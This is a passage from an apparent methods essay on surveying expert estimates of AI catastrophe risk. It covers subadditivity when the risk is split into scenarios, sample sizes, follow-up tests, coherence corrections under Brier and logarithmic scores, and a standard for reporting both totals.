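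2 × 7.85 × 2.25 / 0.164 ≈ 215 people per group

With an SD of 1.5, about two thirds of the answers are within a factor of 4.5 of the typical one, or roughly 1% to 22% if the typical answer is 5%. This looks about right for the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. If log estimates follow a bell curve, the mean is e^(SD²/2) times the median, so those two figures give an SD of 1.53.

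The 2022 tournament suggests an SD much larger than 1.5. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that the 95th percentile of the forecasts for extinction from AI was 489,000 times the 5th percentile, even with the zeros excluded. On a bell curve, that implies an SD of about 4. The shortcut based on the mean and the median gives only about 2.1 for the same forecasts, because the long tail of tiny answers barely affects it. The researchers' survey could have such a tail too, so a surveyor should run a pilot before relying on the 1.5.

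| Ratio to detect | People per group, SD 1.5 | People per group, SD 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 710 | 5,045 |
| 1.5 | 215 | 1,528 |
| 2 | 74 | 523 |

Detecting explicit subadditivity of 1.28, as in the worked example, would take almost 600 people per group, even with the smaller SD. Detecting the invented rise from 6% to 8% in the date test would take about 430 per group. A survey the size of the 2023 one, in which 1,321 researchers answered the general question, could fill six groups of 215.

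The 2022 tournament had roughly 30 AI experts. With two groups of 15 and an SD of 1.5, a surveyor would have only about an 11% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold difference. The true ratio would have to be about 4.6 for the usual 80% chance. With groups this small, the observed ratio has to be at least 2.9 to be statistically significant, so a significant result would overstate a real 1.5-fold effect by a factor of about two or more.

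Something similar may have happened in research on equal shares. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) used 603 Americans to repeat four experiments by Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich. The experiments tested whether rewording a question to suggest two options or many changes the answer. It usually did, but by less than in the original experiments. For one question about the weather, the effect was 0.48 standard deviations, down from 0.87 among the original 42 students. A surveyor who bases the sample size on the early effect sizes will probably recruit too few people.

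### Asking the same person both ways

Most of the variation comes from differences between people, and a surveyor can remove that part by asking each person for both a packed estimate and a set of scenario estimates. If the two log estimates correlate at 0.9 across respondents, the survey would need about 22 people in total to detect a 1.5-fold difference, instead of 430. It would need 43 at a correlation of 0.8 and 108 at 0.5. Thirty experts would be enough if the correlation were at least 0.86, which seems plausible for people with settled views, though nobody knows.

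This design also measures an additivity ratio for each person, which a comparison between groups cannot do.

When the same respondents give both estimates, they can see how the questions are related. Someone who typed 9% five minutes ago may choose scenario estimates that add up to 9%, and the surveyor will record a consistency that the questions created. If the scenarios come first, the "packed" estimate is no longer packed, because the respondent has just read the list. A surveyor could make the connection less obvious, as Koehler and colleagues did, by scattering the AI questions among others, such as questions about pandemics and nuclear war.

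People don't always feel strong pressure to make their answers match. Hill's planners answered the packed question and the separate ones in a single interview, with nothing to disguise the link, and 25 of the 32 still gave separate answers that added up to more than their packed answer.

Leaving a month between the two sets of questions would help people forget their first answers, but their views may change in that time. The surveyor could therefore have a control group answer the packed question both times, to measure how much estimates move because of news or noise when the wording stays the same. Karger and colleagues recommend a statistical method for separating bias from noise in forecasts of existential risk.

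The best compromise is probably to ask everyone both versions of the question in random order. The first answers can then be compared between randomly assigned groups, and they can't be affected by respondents trying to match an earlier answer. If the gap is large between the groups' first answers but small between each person's two answers, respondents probably adjusted their second answer to agree with their first.

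### Follow-up questions

A gap between the groups shows that the questions affected the answers, but not how. Several proposed additions to the study would be easy to make and would narrow down the possible explanations.

The separate group could also estimate the chance that each pair of scenarios happens together, and the surveyor could then subtract the double counting. With three scenarios, the corrected total is the sum of their individual chances, minus the chance of each pair happening together, plus the chance of all three happening together.

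Random error can make this correction too large. The forecaster gave 6%, 4% and 3% to three named scenarios and 2% to the catch-all. Suppose random error adds about 2 points to each answer, as the noise model would imply. Even if she believes the scenarios never overlap, her answers for the three pairs and the triple will average 2% each. The corrected total is then 13 − 6 + 2 + 2, or 11%, so overlap seems to explain 4 of the 6 points between 9% and 15% even though she believes there is none.

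To check whether the overlap is real, the surveyor could give some respondents a rule that puts each case in one category, such as "count only the last major event before the catastrophe". If it is real, the rule should lower the total by about as much as the correction did.

After people have given their estimates, the surveyor could ask which scenarios they had thought about before the survey. Asking before the estimates would unpack the question for everyone. If the list raises estimates mostly among people who found a scenario new, they learned something from it. If it raises estimates just as much among people who had already considered every scenario, learning can't be the main cause. The list might even lower those people's estimates, as Redden and Frederick found with familiar details.

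People are bad at remembering what they used to think, and few AI researchers will want to admit they had never considered war. As a check, right after answering, the packed group could write down which pathways they had in mind. If hardly anyone lists gradual collapse but 90% later say they had considered it, the surveyor should trust the lists over the later answers.

*Support Theory* predicts that splitting survival into separate scenarios will lower estimates of catastrophe. In Hill's experiment, planners who had judged the separate ways out of a search area raised their estimate for "outside" from 19% to 22%, while those who had judged the segments inside it lowered their estimate for "outside" from 16% to 14%. The difference between the two changes was statistically significant, but only 11 of the 32 planners raised their estimate for the side they had split.

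Listing the ways to survive in one question is safer than asking about each separately and subtracting the total from 100%. The probabilities for the segments inside Hill's search area added up to 107% on average, which would leave a negative probability for "outside". If estimates of catastrophe fall when an AI survey lists the ways to survive and rise when it lists the pathways to catastrophe, respondents' numbers depend on which outcome the surveyor spells out. A higher estimate from the separate group would then be poor evidence that the packed group had overlooked a danger.

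Another group could judge eight scenarios instead of four. Under the noise model, and if people drift towards 50% on every page, each extra question adds a fixed amount to the average total. Suppose four scenarios total 15% and eight total 23%. Each question then adds about 2 points, so subtracting 8 points from the four-scenario total leaves about 7%. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* also aims to reduce the effect of how the analyst divides up the possibilities. It models an answer as a mix of support for the event and a prior belief.

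The equal-shares account in Fox and Clemen's *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* implies that if all the scenarios appear on one page, splitting some of them will mainly shift probability to those scenarios from the ones left whole.

A longer list may also contain new ideas, which would make the result harder to interpret. The surveyor could avoid this by splitting each of the original four scenarios by whether it happens on an odd or even date. Otherwise it helps to keep some items the same in both lists, as *Medicine in words and numbers* did with diagnoses. Participants saw either two diagnoses and a catch-all, or a longer list that divided up the catch-all. This allowed separate tests of whether the answers added up to more than 100% and whether the catch-all gained probability when divided. The totals were above 100% even with the short lists, and higher still with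 the long ones.

At the end of the survey, the surveyor could show each respondent her packed estimate and the total of her scenario estimates, and let her revise one or both. Raising the packed estimate suggests the list made her think of something she now wants to include. Lowering the scenario estimates suggests she never meant the higher total. If she changes neither, her scenarios may overlap, so that the total counts some outcomes more than once, or the two estimates may refer to different events. The surveyor should ask her which.

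The display should show the forecaster the sum of her component estimates. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* reports experiments in which people judged an outcome less likely when they saw several component probabilities instead of one total. The effect was 0.7 standard deviations in the basic version, fell to 0.23 with a pie chart, and disappeared in a version with a maths problem. Hill's planners, who didn't see their totals, also barely changed their estimate. Their probabilities for the separate ways out added up to 72%, but they then put "outside" at 22%.

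Changing one packed estimate is less work than changing five scenario estimates, which could bias the result. A button that scales all five scenario estimates up or down together would make the two options equally easy.

**Sorting the same cases.** To measure disagreement about the categories, which none of these tests does, the surveyor could describe a few disasters, such as an AI system engineering a war to seize power, and ask everyone to label them. If people who call this example a war give war 8% and takeover 4%, while people who call it a takeover give the reverse, the two groups probably expect similar futures but classify them differently. If two people label every case the same way and still give very different probabilities, they disagree about AI.

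### Zeros, medians and ratios

Some people answer exactly 0%, which has no logarithm. In the 2022 tournament, 7 of the 163 forecasts of extinction from AI were zeros, six of them from superforecasters. These forecasters probably meant "far too small to matter", but the analyst has to replace each zero with a small positive number or leave it out.

If 4.3% of a group answer zero, as in the tournament, replacing those zeros with one in 100 million instead of one in a million lowers the group's geometric mean by about 18%. The effect would cancel out if every group had the same share of zeros, but the separate group tends to have fewer, because a person's total there is zero only if she answers zero to every scenario. Very small replacement values therefore exaggerate the gap between the packed and separate groups. Leaving the zeros out tends to shrink the gap, because it removes more of the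 lowest answers from the packed group.

A rank test can include answers of zero, which have no logarithm. It tests whether answers in one group tend to be higher than those in the other, and zeros rank lowest. It doesn't measure the ratio between the groups, though, so the analyst still needs logarithms for that and should show the result with at least two different values substituted for zero. Better still, the survey could include a follow-up question for anyone who answers zero, to check whether they mean less than one in a million.

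Medians work well when some answers are zero, but they jump between round numbers. For one of Ding and Feldman's questions, about a share price, the median was 10% with one wording and 5% with the other. The means were 19.8% and 18%, and neither a rank test nor a comparison of means found a reliable difference. The same doubling of the median appears in the surveys that asked AI researchers about losing control. In the separate group, the analyst should also add up each person's answers before taking the median.

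When the same people answer both ways, the ordinary average of their additivity ratios is too high. If one person has a ratio of 2 and another has a ratio of 0.5, they deviate equally in opposite directions, but the average is 1.25. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives a typical ratio of 1.

Plotting each person's ratio against their packed estimate will make the gap seem to grow as the risk shrinks, even if the true ratio is the same for everyone. Anyone whose packed estimate happens to be too low that day will have both a low estimate and a high ratio, so the plot will slope downwards. Sorting people by a packed estimate from a different day fixes this.

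### What each result would mean

The surveyor should write down how they will interpret the results before seeing any data. Ding and Feldman registered a rule for what would count as a successful replication, but realised only after collecting the data that the rule didn't cover an experiment with three separate questions. An AI survey with half a dozen groups would leave far more room to choose a convenient interpretation afterwards.

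| Result | Most likely reading | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| All three main groups give similar totals | The wording has little effect | Too few respondents, or a larger spread than expected |
| List group above packed group, separate group no higher than list group | Implicit subadditivity: naming the scenarios was enough | The list may have taught people something |
| List group equal to packed group, separate group higher | Explicit subadditivity, noise or drift towards 50% | Overlapping scenarios |
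| List group below packed group | Unusual examples, or a question that is hard to take in | A catch-all that people read too narrowly |
| Odd and even dates total more than takeover alone | People can inflate a total without learning anything | A badly defined date |
| Sudden and gradual takeover raise the total, but dates do not | The content of the scenarios matters | Respondents may have halved one figure for the dates |
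| The rise occurs mainly among people who found a scenario new | The list supplied something the packed estimate left out | Poor memory of what they had considered |
| Each extra question adds the same number of points | Noise or drift towards 50% | New ideas in the longer list |
| A rule against double counting removes the gap | The questions overlapped, and people may have been consistent | A rule that excludes some cases altogether |
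| Listing ways to survive lowers the risk, and listing pathways raises it | The answer depends on which side the question spells out | Arguments in either list that changed people's minds |
| Respondents who see their gap mostly raise the packed estimate | They now accept something they had left out | Changing one number is easier than changing five |
| Respondents who see their gap mostly lower the scenarios | The separate questions inflated their answers | They may want to stand by their first answer |
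| Similar totals, but breakdowns that follow how people label the example cases | Disagreement about the categories | Too few example cases |
| Different totals among people who saw the same question and label the cases alike | Real disagreement about the risk | Noise in each person's answer |

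## What to report when the parts and the whole disagree

These tests can help explain a gap, but many surveys are too small for them, and researchers still have to publish a number. Suppose an interviewer asks a forecaster about five scenarios, and she gives 5% to takeover, 4% to misuse, 3% to war, 2% to gradual collapse and 1% to any other cause. These total 15%, but her packed estimate is 9%. The interviewer has already checked that the questions describe the same event and that the scenarios don't overlap.

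He could keep the 9% and lower the scenario estimates to add up to it, or keep the 15% and drop the packed estimate. He could show her both totals and ask her to revise them. Or he could calculate the consistent set of numbers closest to the six she gave.

### Keeping one of the totals

To keep the 9%, he multiplies every scenario by 9/15, so takeover falls to 3% and the catch-all to 0.6%. As with Tetlock's experts, rescaling leaves the distortion in place if the list inflated some scenarios more than others.

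Scaling makes most sense when the correct total is known. If exactly one of four suspects is guilty, their probabilities of guilt have to add up to 100%. The forecaster's 9% is just another of her answers, so there is less reason to scale to it.

If he keeps the 15%, he can publish her scenario estimates as she gave them. But the total then depends on how finely he divided the risk. A list of ten scenarios might have given him 18%.

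Wakker (2002), in *Decision-Principles to Justify Carnap's Updating Method*, suggests correcting biased judgments directly. People give small probabilities too much weight in their decisions even when they know the exact odds, as in a lottery. A researcher could measure this distortion and remove it from the probabilities implied by a person's bets on other events. But the findings Wakker reviews suggest that much, perhaps most, of the inconsistency arises when people judge unknown chances, and the correction would not remove that part.

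### The nearest coherent set

In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues use a method that can change every answer a little. It searches for the coherent set of probabilities with the smallest total squared change from the original answers.

For the forecaster, that means lowering each of the five scenarios by 1 point and raising the packed estimate by 1 point, so that both totals reach 10%. The squared changes sum to 6, compared with 36 for raising only the packed estimate, by 6 points, and 7.2 for lowering only the scenarios, by 1.2 points each.

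For n scenarios, as long as none of them would fall below zero, the result is:

corrected total = packed estimate + (scenario total − packed estimate) / (n + 1)

Suppose he had asked about only two scenarios, and she had given 5% to takeover and 10% to "any other way". Closing the same 6-point gap would then move each of the three numbers by 2 points, and both totals would become 11%. With twenty scenarios that again add up to 15%, both totals would become about 9.3%. The two totals she gave are the same in all three cases, but the published risk falls as the list gets longer.

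This happens because the method gives every answer equal weight. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues point out that it produces the most likely values if each answer is a coherent number plus random error of the same typical size. The sum of five such answers has five times the variance of a single answer, so the formula gives the 15% a fifth of the weight of the 9%.

Averaging her two figures, 9% and 15%, would make sense if her errors were as likely to be too high as too low, but the main explanations for subadditive judgments involve errors in one direction. If the noise model accounts for her whole gap, each answer contains about 1.5 points of upward error and her error-free probability is about 7.7%, which is lower than any average of the two. If instead she overlooked half the risk when she gave the packed estimate, moving from 9% to 10% corrects very little of the mistake.

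Extra questions can also change the result without adding information. If the interviewer had asked for the chance of no catastrophe and she had answered 91%, including that answer would lower the corrected total to about 9.5%. The 91% only repeats her packed estimate, but the method would treat it as a separate answer.

### What the correction guarantees

A mathematical argument supports correcting incoherent answers. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that under any continuous proper scoring rule, every incoherent set of probabilities can be replaced by a coherent set that scores better whatever happens.

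The Brier score for a single answer is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If no catastrophe occurs, the forecaster's six original answers total 0.0136 and the corrected ones total 0.0130. If a takeover causes a catastrophe, the totals are 1.7336 and 1.7330.

The improvement is guaranteed but tiny, and the theorem doesn't show that 10% is better than 9% or 15%. Scaling everything to 9% would score better than the 10% set if no catastrophe occurs, and keeping the 15% would score better if one does.

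Karger and colleagues recommend logarithmic scores for forecasts of existential risk, partly because they are more sensitive to differences between very small probabilities. They also penalize mistaken certainty much more harshly. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinitely bad score, which no later forecast can offset.

The nearest set under the Brier score reduces the forecaster's catch-all to exactly 0%. Under the logarithmic score, the nearest set has a total of about 11.5% and leaves something in the catch-all:

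| | Her answer | Scaled to 9% | Nearest set, Brier score | Nearest set, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 5% | 3% | 4% | 3.8% |
| Misuse | 4% | 2.4% | 3% | 3.1% |
| War | 3% | 1.8% | 2% | 2.3% |
| Gradual collapse | 2% | 1.2% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Any other way | 1% | 0.6% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Total | 15% | 9% | 10% | 11.5% |

The logarithmic version is also much less sensitive to the length of the list. With only two scenarios, the total would be 11.6%. This version roughly divides every scenario by one factor and multiplies the packed estimate by the same factor, so the total stays close to the geometric mean of 9% and 15%. This makes it better for rare events, but it still doesn't show which of her answers was wrong.

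### Tests on questions with known answers

Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues tested the Brier version on forecasts by 160 people. Students forecast share prices and economic indicators, basketball fans forecast two games, and homeowners in Houston answered questions about local house prices and pollution. Each person judged 34 events, 24 of which combined two simpler events with "and" or "or".

Correcting each person's answers lowered the average Brier score by between 9% and 19% in the five groups. The theorem guarantees that the score won't get worse, so the only new finding here is the size of the improvement. In the share-price group, the average fell from 0.309 to 0.273, which is still worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% to every question would have scored. The correction also widened the gap between the average probability people gave to events that happened and to events that didn't,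 which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

A study of 50 British intelligence analysts shows why it matters to know the right total. In *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) asked them how likely an invented detainee was to belong to each of four tribes. The analysts had statistics on each tribe, from which the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. Each analyst's four estimates should have totalled 100%, but the average total was 154% in one group and 177% in another, which had been trained in a standard intelligence technique.

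Moving the answers to the nearest set that totalled 100% cut the average error from 23 percentage points to 15. Simple scaling did slightly better, at 13 points. But when Mandel and colleagues applied the nearest-set correction to random numbers, it cut the average error from 33 points to 21. Random numbers contain no insight to recover, so much of the benefit may come from knowing that the answers must total 100%, and nobody knows what the probabilities of the AI catastrophe scenarios should total.

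Coherence can also help decide whose forecasts to trust. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, corrected each person's answers and then gave more weight to people whose original answers were more consistent. This improved accuracy by up to 30% compared with a simple average.

*The Wisdom of the Coherent*, by Collins, Mandel and colleagues, describes the experiments and reanalyses the data. In all, 58 students judged related statements on 60 topics. On one topic, they judged whether Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, whether Buzz Aldrin was, and whether one of the two was. Weighting by coherence worked best when the related statements were presented far apart, because someone who is guessing may forget an earlier guess and contradict it, while someone who knows that it was Armstrong will still answer consistently.

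An AI survey has little reason to give incoherent respondents less weight. No forecaster knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe in the way that people know who walked on the moon, and someone can be coherent while being certain of either doom or survival. Weighting by coherence also added nothing in the study of intelligence analysts, who had all the relevant information in front of them.

### Does splitting a question improve accuracy?

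Other experiments tested whether people estimate better when they break a problem into pieces. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994), 280 people made 1,078 estimates of ten quantities, either directly or by estimating components that the researchers then combined.

Splitting helped with five of the six very large quantities. Direct estimates of annual US car accidents were typically wrong by a factor of 93, compared with 1.9 for the split estimates. Splitting made the estimates worse for three of the four smaller quantities. The typical error for annual immigration from Argentina rose from a factor of 4.9 to 47.

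MacGregor and Armstrong explain that splitting works best when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. When estimating Argentine immigration, people disagreed about each part as much as about the total. AI scenarios may have the same problem, since the chance of an AI-driven war is not obviously easier to estimate than the chance of an AI catastrophe.

These splits were also multiplicative, like Carlsmith's chain of premises, and the researchers deliberately left out additive ones. Two components that are each 20% too high make a product 44% too high but a sum only 20% too high, so the experiment is weak evidence about lists of pathways, which are additive.

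In April 2019, Gomez, Rios and colleagues asked 96 people in Spain three questions about the next 30 days, including whether Theresa May would call an election (*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, 2024). Participants first estimated the probability directly. They then estimated how likely May was to win an election, and how likely a win would have to be before she would call one.

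The researchers combined these last two answers using four rules, three of which produced more accurate forecasts than the direct answers. The fourth did worse. It assumed that May would certainly call an election if her chances were above the threshold and certainly wouldn't if they were below it. Even with the better rules, about half the forecasts scored worse than an answer of 50% would have. Because the study covered only three events, it is also hard to know whether the rules would work elsewhere.

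All of these studies had correct answers to compare with the estimates, either at the time or within a few weeks. Nobody can run the same check on a forecast for 2100.

### Asking her to revise

Returning both totals to the forecaster has one clear advantage. She may know why they differ, and a formula doesn't.

Gomez and colleagues repeated their direct question after participants had worked through the components. About 69% kept their original answer. Among those who changed it, the average Brier score improved by 0.05, which is large given that answering 50% scores 0.25. But participants chose whether to revise, so those who did may have had the most to correct.

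Brief training may make a forecaster's estimates more consistent. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, tested 43 analysts before and after a short lesson in organising the information in a problem, and their probabilities came closer to adding up afterwards. An interviewer could give similar instruction before asking for revisions, but should keep the original answers. If the forecaster settles on 12% for both the whole and the sum of its parts, a reader who sees only the 12% can't tell that her answer once depended on how the question was asked.

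### Evidence for each total

The argument for 15% is that the packed question may have led her to neglect some pathways, much as the mechanics neglected missing branches of the fault tree. This argument is stronger if she says she had never considered gradual collapse, if she raises her packed estimate after seeing both totals, or if she has evidence about a particular pathway that she didn't use the first time, such as how often major powers have gone to war.

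The argument for reporting 9% is that asking about weak pathways one by one may have inflated her estimates of them. If splitting takeover into odd and even dates also raises her total, or if every extra question adds about the same number of points, the 15% is less trustworthy.

The sizes of the individual answers can also help explain the gap. Suppose one person gives 0.5% to each of thirty scenarios, for a total of 15%, but has a packed estimate of 9%. An upward error of about 0.2 points in every answer would explain the whole 6-point gap. Another person has the same two totals but gives 10% to takeover and 5% to four other scenarios combined. Errors of the same size would explain only about 1 point of that person's gap. The takeover answer alone is higher than the packed estimate, so at least one of those two answers must be wrong, and the interviewer should ask about them first.

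Karger and colleagues argue that forecasters should report what they believe, without building in extra caution, and let policymakers decide how much caution the stakes justify. That seems right here too, although some people would publish the higher total because underestimating an existential risk is worse than overestimating it. A government can prepare for a 15% risk because it fears that 9% is too low, but it needs to know that the same people gave both figures.

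### A reporting standard

Survey researchers should publish both totals, with enough detail for readers to judge the gap, unless there is good evidence for preferring one. They should also state whether each total was given directly by respondents or calculated from their other answers, because readers can easily confuse the two, as happened with the Metaculus forecasts.

Here is how this could look for an invented survey of 120 AI researchers:

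| What to report | Invented survey |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | "What is the probability that AI causes human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over the future, before 1 January 2100?" Each scenario question used the same outcome and deadline. |
| Scenario list | Takeover, misuse, war, gradual collapse, and any other way, including a combination of these |
| Overlap rule | Count each catastrophe once, under the last major event before it. Wars at the end of a gradual collapse count as gradual collapse. |
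| Asked or computed | Researchers gave the packed estimate themselves. The survey team added up each person's scenario estimates. |
| Both totals | Mean packed estimate 9%, mean scenario total 15% |
| Individual additivity ratios | Median 1.4. The ratio was below 1 for 14 people, exactly 1 for 31 and above 1 for 71. Four people had no ratio because their packed estimate was 0%. |

The individual ratios show that most of the researchers gave subadditive estimates. The two averages alone couldn't show this, because a few researchers with very large scenario totals could have produced the same 9% and 15%.

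The survey team should also report the order of the questions. Suppose half the researchers gave the packed estimate first, averaging 8%, and then gave scenario estimates that added up to 13% on average. The other half gave the scenario estimates first, which added up to 17% on average, and then gave packed estimates averaging 10%. The averages across everyone are still 9% and 15%, but the averages for first answers alone are 8% and 17%. Many people therefore probably adjusted their second answer towards their first, and the wording may matter more than the overall averages suggest.

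A newspaper with room for one sentence could write that the researchers' average was 9% when they gave a single figure and 15% when they considered five scenarios separately. If it applied the Brier correction and wrote that researchers put the risk at 10%, it would present the result of a formula as their opinion.
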